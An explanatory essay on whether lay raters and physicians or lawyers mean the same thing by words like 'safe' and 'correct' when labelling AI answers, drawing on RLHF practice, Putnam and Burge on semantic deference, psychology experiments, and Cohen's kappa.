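# Do lay raters and specialists mean the same thing when they rate medical and legal AI answers?

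## How lay people come to rate specialist answers, and what sharing a concept means

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT train language models on people's ratings of answers, so that the models write more of what people rated highly. They use further ratings to test the result. Some of the answers concern medicine or law. The people who rate them may be specialists, such as physicians and lawyers, who have professional training in the field of the answer, or lay raters, who do not. A cardiologist is therefore a lay rater when the answer is about tenancy law.

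A company may ask lay raters or specialists whether an answer is correct, safe or complete. A lay rater has to interpret the technical terms in the answer, as well as the words "correct" and "safe". If the rater understands "correct" or "safe" differently from a doctor or a lawyer, the company trains and tests its model on a standard it did not intend. Experiments can partly answer whether the meanings differ. The question also involves an old problem in the philosophy of language, which is how people can use words that only experts know how to apply.

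### From a question to a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a prompt, the text that a user types. Suppose a woman writes that she has had a cough and a slight fever for four days, and asks what it might be. The model writes two answers. Answer A is that she probably has acute bronchitis, which usually clears up by itself within a few weeks, and it lists the symptoms that should send her to a doctor. Answer B gives the same advice but calls the illness "a chest cold", its everyday name. A rater sees both answers with an instruction, such as to pick the more helpful and less harmful one, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The judgement that the rater records is called the label.

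When several people rate the same pair of answers, the company combines their labels, often by majority vote. Engineers then use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer, and adjust the assistant until its answers score well. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes this process, along with some related methods that train directly on the preferences without a reward model. Either way, what a rater understood or misunderstood affects the assistant only through the label.

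A preference label carries very little information. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes raters who mark their preference on a five-point scale, or on an eight-point scale that rules out ties. Even the eight-point ratings are usually reduced to "A" or "B" before the reward model is trained on them. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both can be wrong. Some projects instead collect a score for each answer separately. On Lambert's sample scale, the top score goes to an answer that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful", so a single number covers both medical accuracy and readability. A lay rater can judge readability from her own reading, but usually not medical accuracy.

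Labels and rubrics are also used to test models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and physicians wrote the rubrics for scoring the models' replies.

Researchers also need human labels to check LLM judges, the language models that rate answers in place of people. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians independently labelled machine-written answers to 3,800 clinical questions, with five answers per question. All ten rated the answers to 200 of the questions. Two physicians rated the answers to each remaining question, and a third was brought in if the two disagreed on any answer. The LLM judges are scored against these labels, so if lay people had supplied them, a judge would have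 scored well by matching lay usage.

### Who rates medical and legal answers now

The early laboratories did not select raters for medical or legal knowledge. In 2022, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, asked crowdworkers to judge what was "helpful" and "harmless" and, in a passage that Coyne quotes, "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". OpenAI gave its raters more guidance for its InstructGPT models that year. It wrote instructions, answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and treated 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off in hiring. This helped OpenAI find raters who judged as its researchers did, but it doesn't help raters judge an answer about a drug interaction that the researchers also know nothing about.

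In December 2024, Google told an outsourcing firm to stop letting its contractors skip prompts outside their expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed a TechCrunch report on internal guidance. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped. The new guideline read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge."

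Since then, companies have spent a good deal of money on hiring specialists. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reported in January 2026 that Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals to critique model output, took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and that legal experts were among those it sought. One of its physicians, Alice Chiao, used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes how Mercor's experts grade answers with a rubric they wrote after consulting others in their field. In OpenAI's own network, more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example answers for accuracy, clarity, completeness, suitable caution and usefulness, according to the company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*.

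None of this shows what share of medical and legal labels comes from specialists. The companies give counts of doctors and reviewed answers in their own publicity. Lambert notes that no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He does write that "professional workforces" now generate the data for the most popular models, but the phrase covers people who rate answers for a living, including crowdworkers, and doesn't imply a medical or law degree. The safest reading is that specialists now commonly check answers when a company has identified them as medical or legal and is willing to pay for the check. There is more evidence for medicine than for law, where it consists mostly of job advertisements.

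Experts' higher pay is one reason to expect lay ratings to persist. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a September 2026 article in the Swedish publication Dagens PS, reports that Mercor was offering doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150, compared with about $31 for the average AI trainer. Mercor's chief executive said demand for experts was three to four times what the company could supply. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* relays a higher figure for one civil rights attorney. It adds that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, so lay people presumably still do some of the rating there.

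Ordinary users are the other large source. Assistants sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. Lambert says that developers may use the results for training or only for evaluation, depending on the application. People ask about their health in these settings too. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 103,575 prompts with paired answers from public preference collections, chiefly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. Of these prompts, 7,034 were medical, about one in fifteen. The existing labels mostly reflected general users' judgement.

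Lyu and colleagues then had three physicians relabel each medical pair. The physicians' choices matched the users' original labels 60 to 64% of the time. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. (The paper reports a kappa of 0.47 for the physicians, but kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can't be compared directly with a simple match rate.) The users therefore differed from the physicians about six to ten percentage points more often than the physicians differed from each other, and most of the mismatch is no more than would be expected between two physicians.

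Researchers also recruit lay people deliberately, but often ask them different questions from the ones they ask specialists. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five licensed physicians and ten lay participants rate three models' answers to the same 30 patient questions from an online forum. The physicians scored medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, among other things. The lay participants scored how easy the answer was to understand, whether they could act on it, and whether it seemed trustworthy. This division is sensible for learning about the models, but it cannot show whether the two groups share a concept, because they never applied the same word to the same answer.

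### Technical words in the answer and in the question

Some of the words a lay rater could misunderstand are in the answer itself. A doctor who calls a test "negative" means that it did not find what it was meant to detect, which is often good news. A lawyer who writes that a contract lacks "consideration" means that one side gave nothing in exchange for the other's promise, not that anyone was thoughtless. Because the professions have more or less settled uses for these terms, a lay reading of them can be wrong.

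The other words, "safe", "correct", "harmful" and "complete", appear in the question put to the rater. They belong to everyday English, so it is less obvious whose usage should count. Coyne observes that a rater who has to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to follow company policy, the community's standards or her own sense of the words. He suspects that this contributes to the low agreement among raters that many projects report. He thinks that judging a matter of medical fact requires knowledge of the subject, which is the case for hiring physicians. To judge what a community finds offensive, he would want a representative sample of that community.

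A rater may understand "safe" exactly as a physician does and still mark a safe answer as unsafe because she misread a term in it. Her label records only "unsafe", not the reason for it.

### Concept, extension and application

A concept here means the idea a person uses to decide whether something belongs to a kind. A word's extension is everything the word is true of. In medicine, "acute" describes an illness that comes on suddenly, so the extension of "acute illness" includes a heart attack and a cold someone caught yesterday, but not a lung disease that has developed over twenty years, however serious. A person's application of a word is how they actually sort cases under it, which can differ from the word's extension.

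A lay person may understandably think that "acute" means severe, since people use it in roughly that sense when they describe a shortage or an embarrassment. A doctor uses it to mean sudden. Both will call heart attacks and appendicitis acute. They will disagree only about illnesses that are sudden and mild, or slow and severe, so anyone who tested them on heart attacks and appendicitis would conclude that they shared the concept.

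Two people can share a concept in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, their words correctly apply to the same things, even if one of them makes mistakes in sorting. In the stronger sense, they also sort cases the same way, including unusual ones. Philosophers have argued that a person can share a concept in the weaker sense by deferring to experts on what the word means. But a label records only how the rater applied the word. Her willingness to accept a doctor's correction doesn't affect the label unless a doctor actually corrects her.

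### Three causes behind one label

Suppose a lay rater compares the two answers about the cough, prefers B, and marks A as alarming, but a physician finds neither alarming. This disagreement can arise in at least three ways.

The rater may take "acute" to mean severe, and so read answer A as a diagnosis of serious lung disease for a woman with a slight fever. He and the physician still agree on what "alarming" means. His mark is reasonable given how he reads "acute", and the assurance that the illness usually clears up by itself may only seem to him to contradict the diagnosis. He should withdraw the mark if he learns that "acute" refers to how suddenly the illness began.

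The rater may instead lack a fact. She knows that "acute" means sudden, but all she knows of bronchitis is that an uncle went into hospital with it, so she does not believe the answer when it says the illness usually passes. A reliable account of the usual course of the illness would change her mind, but a definition of "acute" would not.

The third possibility is that the lay rater and the physician have different standards of what matters. The lay rater knows the word and the facts, but thinks a worried reader is better off without the clinical name. The physician thinks the reader should have the name so that she can look it up or repeat it to a pharmacist. A dictionary or textbook can't settle this disagreement, and it is far from clear that the physician is the one to follow, since lay raters are rather well placed to judge what frightens lay readers.

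Physicians also care about whether an answer is alarming. Chiao told Gold that she steps in when an answer "could be alarmist", and one of the principles Lyu and colleagues drew up with their physicians is to use calm, non-alarmist language when an illness might be serious. The same paper reports that many of the physicians' edits to rubrics drafted by a language model went beyond correcting facts and concerned emphasis on safety and manner of communication. Because the physicians were correcting a model's work, their edits are only indirect evidence about lay raters, but they suggest that a fair part of what specialists add concerns standards.

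The three raters are indistinguishable in the training data because each recorded "B". The reward model learns from all of them that B is the better answer. A majority vote helps only if the raters' reasons differ enough to lead them to different answers. If most lay people read "acute" as "severe", ten raters will make the same mistake as one. Raters can also choose the same label without sharing a concept. If the physician had also picked B, because she thought it was easier to follow, the first rater would have agreed with her for a reason she would reject. Users and physicians disagreed on 36 to 40% of pairs in *ClinAlign*, and those disagreements could come from any mixture of the three causes, along with carelessness.

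The causes of a disagreement are hardest to separate when the disputed word is evaluative. If a lay rater calls an answer "safe" and a physician does not, they may draw the boundary of "safe" in different places or weigh a small risk of missing pneumonia differently, and these may not be separate causes. One way to make progress is to ask both raters again, replacing "safe" with what each might have meant, such as whether someone who follows the answer could put off treatment she needs. If they now agree, they had been using "safe" to answer different questions. If they still disagree, one of them may be missing a fact about pneumonia, and the next step is to supply it.

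## What deferring to specialists does for the meaning of a word

Giving a lay rater a fact about pneumonia helps only if she and the physician are both thinking about pneumonia. Her idea of pneumonia may be no more than "a serious chest infection", which also fits several other illnesses, so something else must connect her word with that one disease. In the 1970s the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that this connection depends partly on other people. Many later philosophers took them to mean that lay people borrow a word's meaning by deferring to experts, but that reading is now disputed.

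### Putnam on gold, elms and beeches

Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) attacks two assumptions that philosophers had usually held together. The first is that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain state of mind. The second is that a word's meaning fixes its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Together they imply that two people in exactly the same state of mind must apply a word to the same things, but Putnam described cases in which they don't.

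Putnam's best-known example is set on an imaginary planet, Twin Earth. It resembles ours down to the people on it, except that the liquid in its lakes is a different compound, which Putnam calls XYZ. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double could therefore have had all the same thoughts about what they drank, yet Putnam held that the man's word referred to H2O and the double's to XYZ. People use "water" for the stuff around them and for whatever is the same liquid, even if it takes them another fifty years to discover what makes it the same.

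There were no experts on water in 1750, so this case doesn't yet involve specialists. Putnam then supposes that pans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminium". Ordinary speakers can't tell the two metals apart, but a metallurgist from either planet easily could. Ordinary speakers on the two planets may have exactly the same idea of "aluminium", but they use the word for different metals.

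Putnam's next example comes from ordinary life. He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of each was exactly the same, a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm", the word still referred to elms. If he had called a beech an elm, he would have been wrong, and nothing in his concept of an elm explains why.

Putnam called his explanation the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but most don't need to know the test because they can "rely on a special subclass of speakers". The community as a whole therefore has a way of recognising gold that most of its members lack. Putnam hypothesised that every linguistic community has at least some words like this. He compared them to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate. Philosophers had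 tended to think of words as tools that one person can use alone, like a hammer.

An ordinary speaker still has to know what Putnam called the stereotype, a conventional description of a typical member of the kind. The stereotype of a tiger is good enough to recognise most tigers. For an elm it is hardly more than "a deciduous tree", and for molybdenum it may be just "a metal". A stereotype can even be wrong. By this standard, a lay rater who thinks of pneumonia as a serious chest infection knows the word "pneumonia" and uses it to refer to the same disease as her doctor does.

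### Burge's patient

Putnam knew that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Burge considered a man who misunderstands a word without realising it. Sakai's *Incomplete Understanding Without Analyticity* (2022) sets out the argument in three steps.

Burge's thought experiment begins with a man who speaks English competently and knows a fair amount about arthritis. In the version McKinsey gives in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, the man correctly believes that he has long had arthritis in his ankles. One day he tells his doctor that he now has it in his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and concludes that he must have something else in his thigh. He doesn't protest that he had been using "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments. Burge takes him to have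 had a false belief about arthritis.

Burge then asks us to imagine the same man in a different community. His body, his sensations and everything he has heard or said are the same up to the moment he speaks to the doctor. But in this community doctors, dictionary writers and well-informed lay people apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh, so the doctor has no reason to correct him.

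The second community's word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, since it also covers other ailments. Burge calls the wider condition "tharthritis". The imagined man believes, perhaps truly, that he has tharthritis in his thigh, while the actual man believes, falsely, that he has arthritis there. Since the two men are alike in every internal respect, the difference between their beliefs must come from how the people around them use the word. Burge adds that the patient could have died as soon as he had spoken. His belief was about arthritis before anyone corrected him, and would have been even if nobody had.

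Burge did not claim that every misuse works like this, because some errors are so large that we reinterpret the word instead. If a man says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast, we take him to mean orange juice and don't conclude that he has a strange belief about apes.

The rater who takes "acute" to mean severe falls between these examples. He is less mistaken than the speaker who thinks "orangutan" names a drink, and he would probably accept a doctor's correction. But "acute", unlike "arthritis", also has an everyday sense. Putnam treats a word with several senses as several words that look alike. On that approach, the rater may have no false belief about what doctors call acute illness, and has only mistaken the medical word for the everyday one. Burge's argument applies more easily to "bronchitis", which has no separate everyday sense.

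Philosophers also disagree about what sort of mistake the patient made. According to Sakai, Wikforss argued that Burge's argument requires a mistake about the concept. If doctors had discovered that arthritis affects only the joints, the imagined community might have the same concept but a different theory of the disease. Sakai agrees that the argument depends on incomplete understanding, but denies that incomplete understanding requires truths by definition. He says that someone who doesn't think that birds fly has an incomplete grasp of the concept of a bird, although "birds fly" isn't true by definition. Burge gave little importance to the distinction between conceptual and factual error.

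The uncertain line between meaning and fact also makes it harder to tell whether a lay rater misread a word or lacked a fact. The doctor's remark that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints both explains the word and describes the disease. With disease names in particular, it may often be impossible to say whether someone who was corrected learned a meaning or a fact.

### Deferring about words and about facts

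Curtis Brown's 2022 entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the now common reading of Putnam and Burge, that we defer to experts about what exactly we are thinking about. Cappelen and Deutsch quote the passage in *Reference Without Deference*. On this reading, Burge's patient has thoughts about arthritis because he lets doctors settle what "arthritis" applies to.

This kind of deference is semantic, meaning that the speaker intends her word to refer to whatever specialists use it to refer to. Deference is epistemic when the speaker believes what specialists say about the subject. Moldovan (2016), in *Deference and Stereotypes*, credits the distinction to the philosopher Keith Donnellan and illustrates it with a patient who says, "I do not have arthritis." The patient relies on the medical community for the exact sense of "arthritis", and on her own physician for the claim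 that she doesn't have it. If the physician is wrong, the patient's statement is false but still about arthritis.

People can defer to specialists about what a word means without deferring to them about the facts, and vice versa. A man who thinks doctors are wrong, and that bronchitis never clears up by itself, contradicts them only if he uses "bronchitis" for the illness they call by that name. Another man may believe everything his doctor tells him and still use "acute" in his own way, because it has never occurred to him that the doctor means something different.

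### The case against deference

Cappelen and Deutsch accept epistemic deference. If you want to learn about arthritis, they say, you should listen to people who know about it. But they reject the idea that semantic deference explains how lay people and experts come to talk about the same things.

Cappelen and Deutsch begin by denying that Putnam or Burge held this view. The word "deference" appears in neither of the two famous papers. On their reading, Putnam's remark about relying on a special subclass of speakers concerns only how we find out whether a ring is gold. Burge simply stipulates that the imagined community uses "arthritis" differently. Doctors help set that usage, but they aren't essential, and Cappelen and Deutsch give a parallel case without experts. In their case, Max knows a doorman in Hoboken only by the name "Alfred". If the doorman's parents had given that name to his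 identical twin instead, and the twin had taken the job, Max's word would have referred to the twin, even if nothing in Max's head had been different.

Cappelen and Deutsch are more convincing about Burge than about Putnam. In Putnam's hypothesis, the lay use of some words "depends upon a structured cooperation" with the speakers who know the criteria. He also writes that the state of the linguistic community fixes a word's extension where the individual's state of mind cannot. So in his view, lay people depend on specialists for what their words mean, as well as for knowing what is gold. But he didn't say that each lay speaker has to have an attitude of deference to specialists, which is the attitude Cappelen and Deutsch argue against.

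If a lay speaker does have to defer, it is hard to say to whom. A rheumatologist who speaks only Mandarin may know more about arthritis than anyone else, but it is hard to see how she could influence the meaning of an English word she has never heard. A linguist may know the whole history of the word "arthritis" and understand the disease no better than a patient does. Even a doctor who knows the disease and speaks English can be wrong about the word. Cappelen and Deutsch imagine a leading authority who speaks English as a second language and thinks that "arthritis" also covers conditions outside the joints. Surely her mistake doesn't change what the rest of us mean. We could count only the doctors who use the word correctly, but then something other than their use must determine which uses are correct.

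A defender might reply that the profession as a whole sets the usage, so one doctor's slip makes no difference. Cappelen and Deutsch partly answer this with another case, in which all the leading English-speaking experts use a Latin term among themselves and are careless with "arthritis".

Cappelen and Deutsch's main argument is a series of counterexamples about beliefs about experts. They are modelled on the work of Saul Kripke, who showed that people can refer to someone by name even if most of what they believe about him is false. Some people defer to the wrong authorities on arthritis because they think religious gurus are the real ones. There are no experts on tallness to defer to, but people talk about tallness without difficulty. Cappelen recalls being on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and points out that if the plane had crashed, everyone else could still have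 used the word "quotation". Finally, a man who sees experts as part of a repressive system may refuse on principle to defer to any of them, but he can still use "arthritis" to talk about arthritis.

The most convincing case is that of a person who refuses to defer to specialists. If a man who rejects medicine says his arthritis comes from bad air, his doctor will want to tell him he is wrong, but can do so only if they are both talking about arthritis.

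According to Cappelen and Deutsch, deferring to someone isn't enough to make your word refer to the same thing as theirs either. If Bob uses "dog" to mean cat, and Max wants his "dog" to mean whatever Bob means by it, Max's sentence "I own a dog" still doesn't mean that he owns a cat. This would be true even if Bob knew more about animals.

They make the same case against deferring to the community at large. Kripke had suggested that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Cappelen and Deutsch's counterexample is Alfred, an anarchist who has read Kripke and trained himself never to form that intention. A neighbour tells him that the noise at night comes from a new baby, Alpha. When Alfred later complains that he wishes Alpha wouldn't scream so much, he is plainly complaining about the baby.

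They think a network of causal connections between past and present speakers sustains a word's shared meaning. They don't specify which connections are needed, and think it a mistake to expect a neat set of conditions. That leaves their account rather sketchy, and allows their opponents to suggest that some form of deference is among the connections.

### What defenders can say

Moldovan surveys earlier work that provides much of the reply. François Recanati (2000) holds that speakers defer implicitly whenever they use a word they haven't fully mastered, usually without intending to or noticing. He represents this with a "deferential operator", an unspoken element that affects what the word contributes to the truth of the sentence. Stojanovic and colleagues (2005) keep the idea of implicit deference without the operator and call it default deference. They contrast it with deliberate deference,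 where a speaker signals that she is borrowing someone else's usage, for instance by quoting a phrase in French.

If deference is a default, Alfred may be deferring even though he announces that he defers to nobody. He learned the baby's name from a neighbour and now uses it to complain about that same baby, and perhaps that is enough to count as deferring. Cappelen and Deutsch anticipate this reply. They ask which behaviour counts as deferring and stipulate that, whatever it is, Alfred will refuse to do it. This stipulation is less persuasive than their other examples. Suppose Alfred starts calling a different baby "Alpha" and continues after the neighbours point out the mix-up, and he does the same in every similar case. After a while it would be reasonable to doubt that he is using their name at all.

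Default deference may then survive the objection, but only because it requires so little. Someone can defer in this sense without respecting specialists, knowing who they are or planning to consult them. Deferring in this way means little more than speaking the same language as they do.

Moldovan disagrees with Recanati and argues that deference is always intentional, because people can try to defer and fail. His example is a beginner in English who repeats the sentence "I have seen tigers in the street today" without knowing what the words mean. The student intends to use the words in their standard sense, but it would be misleading to say that he is talking about tigers. As Putnam had said, a speaker also needs the stereotype, which is what people generally think the thing is like. This answers the point about "dog" and "cat", since Moldovan never claims that the intention is enough by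 itself. It doesn't help with the man who refuses to defer to experts, because he already knows the stereotype of arthritis.

On balance, Cappelen and Deutsch seem right that people don't need a deferential attitude towards specialists to share a word with them. It remains open whether they need some weaker disposition to use the word as other speakers do.

### Having the word without being able to sort

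The two sides agree that a person can use a word for the same things as a specialist and still be unable to pick those things out, which is the point that matters most for ratings. Putnam built his argument on this fact, and Cappelen and Deutsch call it about as close to uncontroversial as anything in the field. If Putnam had tried to pick out the elms in a hundred photographs, half of elms and half of beeches, he would presumably have done no better than chance, even though his word "elm" meant the same as a botanist's.

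The outcome of the argument over deference doesn't matter here. A person can intend to use "elm" as botanists do, or learn the word through a chain of speakers leading back to the first person who used it, and still not know the shape of an elm leaf.

The division of labour works for gold because people can easily consult an expert when in doubt, a condition Putnam mentions in passing. A buyer who is unsure about a ring takes it to a jeweller. Putnam knew he was unsure about elms, but Burge's patient had no such doubt about his own word and learned of his mistake only because he happened to be talking to a doctor. A lay rater who is sure that "acute" means severe has no reason to ask anyone, and she may have nobody to ask while rating a batch of answers.

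We have grounds for calling a lay rater's label a mistake if she and specialists use the word to refer to the same thing. Suppose she marks a statement about bronchitis as incorrect because she thinks the word covers any bad cough. If she means by "bronchitis" what doctors mean, she has said something false about bronchitis. If she means only "what I call bronchitis", her judgement might be true, and a physician who disagreed would be talking about something else. Putnam and Burge give a reason to treat the physician's judgement as the standard for such words.

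### Do ordinary speakers follow specialists?

Psychologists have tested whether people sort things differently after hearing a specialist's opinion, with mixed results. Whether people must defer to specialists for their words to refer is a question for philosophers.

In an early experiment, Malt (1990) asked people about objects halfway between two categories. For natural things, such as a tree halfway between an oak and a maple, 75% chose to "ask an expert" which it was. For artefacts, such as something between a boat and a ship, 63% preferred to "call it whichever you want". Braisby (2003) describes these results in *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds* and points out that people who want an expert's opinion may still not adopt it.

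Braisby therefore gave people the opinion. His participants, all psychology students, read about four household substances: water, salt, soap and vitamin C. In one scenario, they had bought a bottle of water and learned that a new process had changed its chemistry so much that the manufacturer had to give it a new formula. In one version it still looked, smelled and tasted like water, and in another it smelled unusual. Sixty students were about evenly divided on whether the altered substances were still water, salt, soap and vitamin C, which showed that these were borderline cases.

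Another sixty students read the same scenarios but were also told either that most chemists considered the liquid to be water or that most considered it not to be. Each student saw both versions for every substance. On average, they accepted the usual name for 3.0 out of 4 substances when the chemists did, and for 0.4 when the chemists did not, a shift of about 65% of the answers. Braisby gave a further sixty students the opinion of shoppers instead of chemists, and the averages were 1.9 and 1.1, a shift of 20%.

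Averages don't show how individuals differed, so Braisby also counted the students who responded the same way throughout. Braisby and Hanlon (2010), in *Categorisation, Deference and Cognitive Style*, made the same count with 40 people, half of them students and half employed local residents. In their scenarios, biologists gave opinions about genetically modified apples, potatoes, salmon and chickens.

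| Experiment | Whose opinion | Always followed it | Never changed their answer | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braisby | Chemists | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Braisby | Shoppers | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Braisby and Hanlon | Biologists | 53% | 35% | 13% |

An earlier experiment by Braisby on biological kinds gave figures close to those in the last row: 62% always followed the biologists, 31% never did and 7% were mixed. So about half to three-fifths of people consistently let a scientist decide whether something counts as water or an apple. A substantial minority ignore the scientist, at least for living things.

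Some people may be more inclined than others to rely on outside guidance. Braisby and Hanlon asked their participants to find a simple shape hidden in a complicated figure. Of those who found this harder, 89% always followed the biologists, compared with 23% of those who found it easier. The study had only 40 people, so these percentages depend on a handful of individuals. If the difference is real, though, two rater pools with the same medical knowledge could respond differently to a specialist's advice.

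The experiments also don't separate the two kinds of deference. A student who reads that chemists still call the altered liquid water may infer a fact about the liquid, that the change was chemically trivial, or she may let chemists decide what "water" covers. The students who followed the shoppers probably didn't do so because they thought shoppers knew chemistry. They may have wanted to use an everyday word as other people do, which is deference to the community rather than to experts. All the cases were borderline by design. A person who is already unsure loses little by following a chemist, so these results may overstate how readily she would give up a judgement she was confident of.

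Cappelen and Deutsch could accept all of this. On their view, the people who ignored the chemists still used "water" to refer to water. The findings are more of a problem for the assumption that ordinary people regard hidden structure as decisive, which would give them a reason to follow the scientists who study it. Malt (1994) found that people were less likely to count tears than pond water as water, even though they believed tears contained more H2O. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe gave lay people the Twin Earth case in four experiments. Participants tended to think the liquid there is water in one sense but not in another, whereas philosophers had generally taken it as obvious that it isn't water. Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) also concluded that ordinary word use doesn't support the idea that such words stand for hidden essences.

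These experiments mostly ask people to judge an unusual case. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) objects to testing theories of reference against people's intuitions about what a word refers to, and recommends getting people to use the word instead. Its own tests of usage still found no single pattern. What a biological term referred to depended partly on the descriptions people associated with it and partly on the history of its use. The paper concludes that no one theory is likely to fit all words for natural kinds.

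In law, lay people seem more willing to leave the meaning of words to specialists. Many American judges give the words of a statute their ordinary meaning, on the grounds that the public will understand them that way. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) tested this principle in *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, treating Putnam's division of linguistic labour as a hypothesis about how the public reads law. Across five studies with 4,365 participants in all, lay people paid close attention to the kind of text in front of them and regularly took terms in law to have technical legal meanings. They also credited legal experts with special knowledge of what such terms mean and deferred to their interpretations.

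These results can't be compared with Braisby's percentages because the tasks were different, but they suggest that lay readers notice when a word might have a legal meaning. A tenant who reads that her agreement lacks "consideration" may well suspect that the word has a legal sense. She then has a reason to ask somebody, but she doesn't yet know what the word means or whether the statement is correct.

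For many purposes, a layperson doesn't need to know the precise meaning of a legal term. According to *What Is Original Public Meaning* (2024), the lay public needed only a general understanding of legal language to play its part, while officials needed the precise meaning to carry out their duties. Gold works in much the same way, since people who wear gold rings can leave the testing to others. But a person who has to judge whether a legal answer is correct is doing the specialist's job and needs the precise meaning.

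### Words that specialists do not govern

Putnam thought that only some words work like "gold". "Chair" involves no division of labour, he says, because anyone who knows the word can recognise a chair. "Water" involved none until chemistry gave some people a better test than looking and tasting. A word therefore has specialists when some people have developed a test for what it applies to that other speakers lack but are willing to rely on. Words for artefacts can have specialists too. Moldovan repeats Donnellan's example of the carburettor, which a mechanic can tell from similar devices but most drivers can't.

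Lay people don't defer to doctors about the word "pain" as they do about "arthritis". A doctor can tell a patient that the pain in his thigh isn't arthritis, and perhaps what is causing it, but she can't correct him about whether it hurts. If they disagree about that, he has no reason to give up his view as Burge's patient did. Doctors have authority over medicine's technical terms for kinds and causes of pain, but a lay person's use of the plain word doesn't depend on those terms.

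The same goes for "helpful". Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant what to do about a broken boiler, and the answer is accurate but so dense that she can't work out whom to write to. A lawyer rates it as helpful, but the tenant doesn't. The lawyer knows more about housing law, but has no test for helpfulness comparable to a jeweller's test for gold. If anything, the tenant is the better judge of whether the answer helped her. She might misjudge an answer that seems helpful but is legally wrong, which could cost her money. She would need the lawyer's knowledge of the law to discover the mistake, but she wouldn't need the lawyer to explain what "helpful" means.

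"Correct" is also an everyday word, although lay raters often can't tell whether an answer is correct. A rater who doesn't know whether a dose is correct still understands the word. She lacks a fact about the drug, and should defer to a pharmacist for it. In Donnellan's terms, her deference would be epistemic, because a better grasp of the meaning of "correct" wouldn't help her judge the dose.

It is harder to say whether specialists settle the meaning of "safe". A physician knows better than a lay person how often a cough like the one in the question turns out to be pneumonia, but knowing this doesn't settle how small the risk must be before advice to stay at home counts as safe. Physicians may share a professional threshold, though they can disagree about it. If a company writes that threshold into its instructions, it gives "safe" a technical sense for the task, much as Burge's imagined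 community gave "arthritis" a wider one. Without such an instruction, it isn't clear that a lay rater with a stricter or looser threshold has misunderstood the word.

Nobody has drawn up a list of the words whose meaning ordinary speakers leave to specialists. *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism* outlines a survey that would help to produce one, but gives no results. The survey would test whether people revise how they apply words such as "contract" and "summer" when they learn more about what those words refer to, as they might with "bird". A rater who reads that acute bronchitis is usually harmless has to interpret three sorts of word. Doctors decide what counts as bronchitis. "Acute" has a medical sense and an everyday one, and the rater has to notice which the answer uses. With "harmless", a doctor can tell her what the illness is likely to do, but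 the two of them may still differ over how much coughing counts as harm.

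## How to measure whether two groups share a concept

A researcher who suspects that lay raters and physicians use "safe" differently usually starts by having both label the same answers and counting how often the labels match, but this count is easy to misread. In this invented example, a lay rater and a specialist each mark the same 100 medical answers as safe or unsafe.

| | Specialist: safe | Specialist: unsafe | Total |
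|---|---|---|---|
| Lay rater: safe | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Lay rater: unsafe | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The lay rater and the specialist agree on 75 of the 100 answers. Someone who marked every answer safe without reading any would have agreed with the specialist on 80, because the specialist rated 80 safe.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the lay rater had scattered her 85 "safe" marks at random, both people would have said "safe" on about 68% of the answers (0.85 × 0.80) and "unsafe" on about 3% (0.15 × 0.20). Luck alone would therefore give 71% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two raters covered:

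κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.75 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.14

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows which way the lay rater errs, which kappa does not. The specialist calls 20 answers unsafe and the lay rater catches 5 of them, so a company that relied on the lay rater would let the other 15 through.

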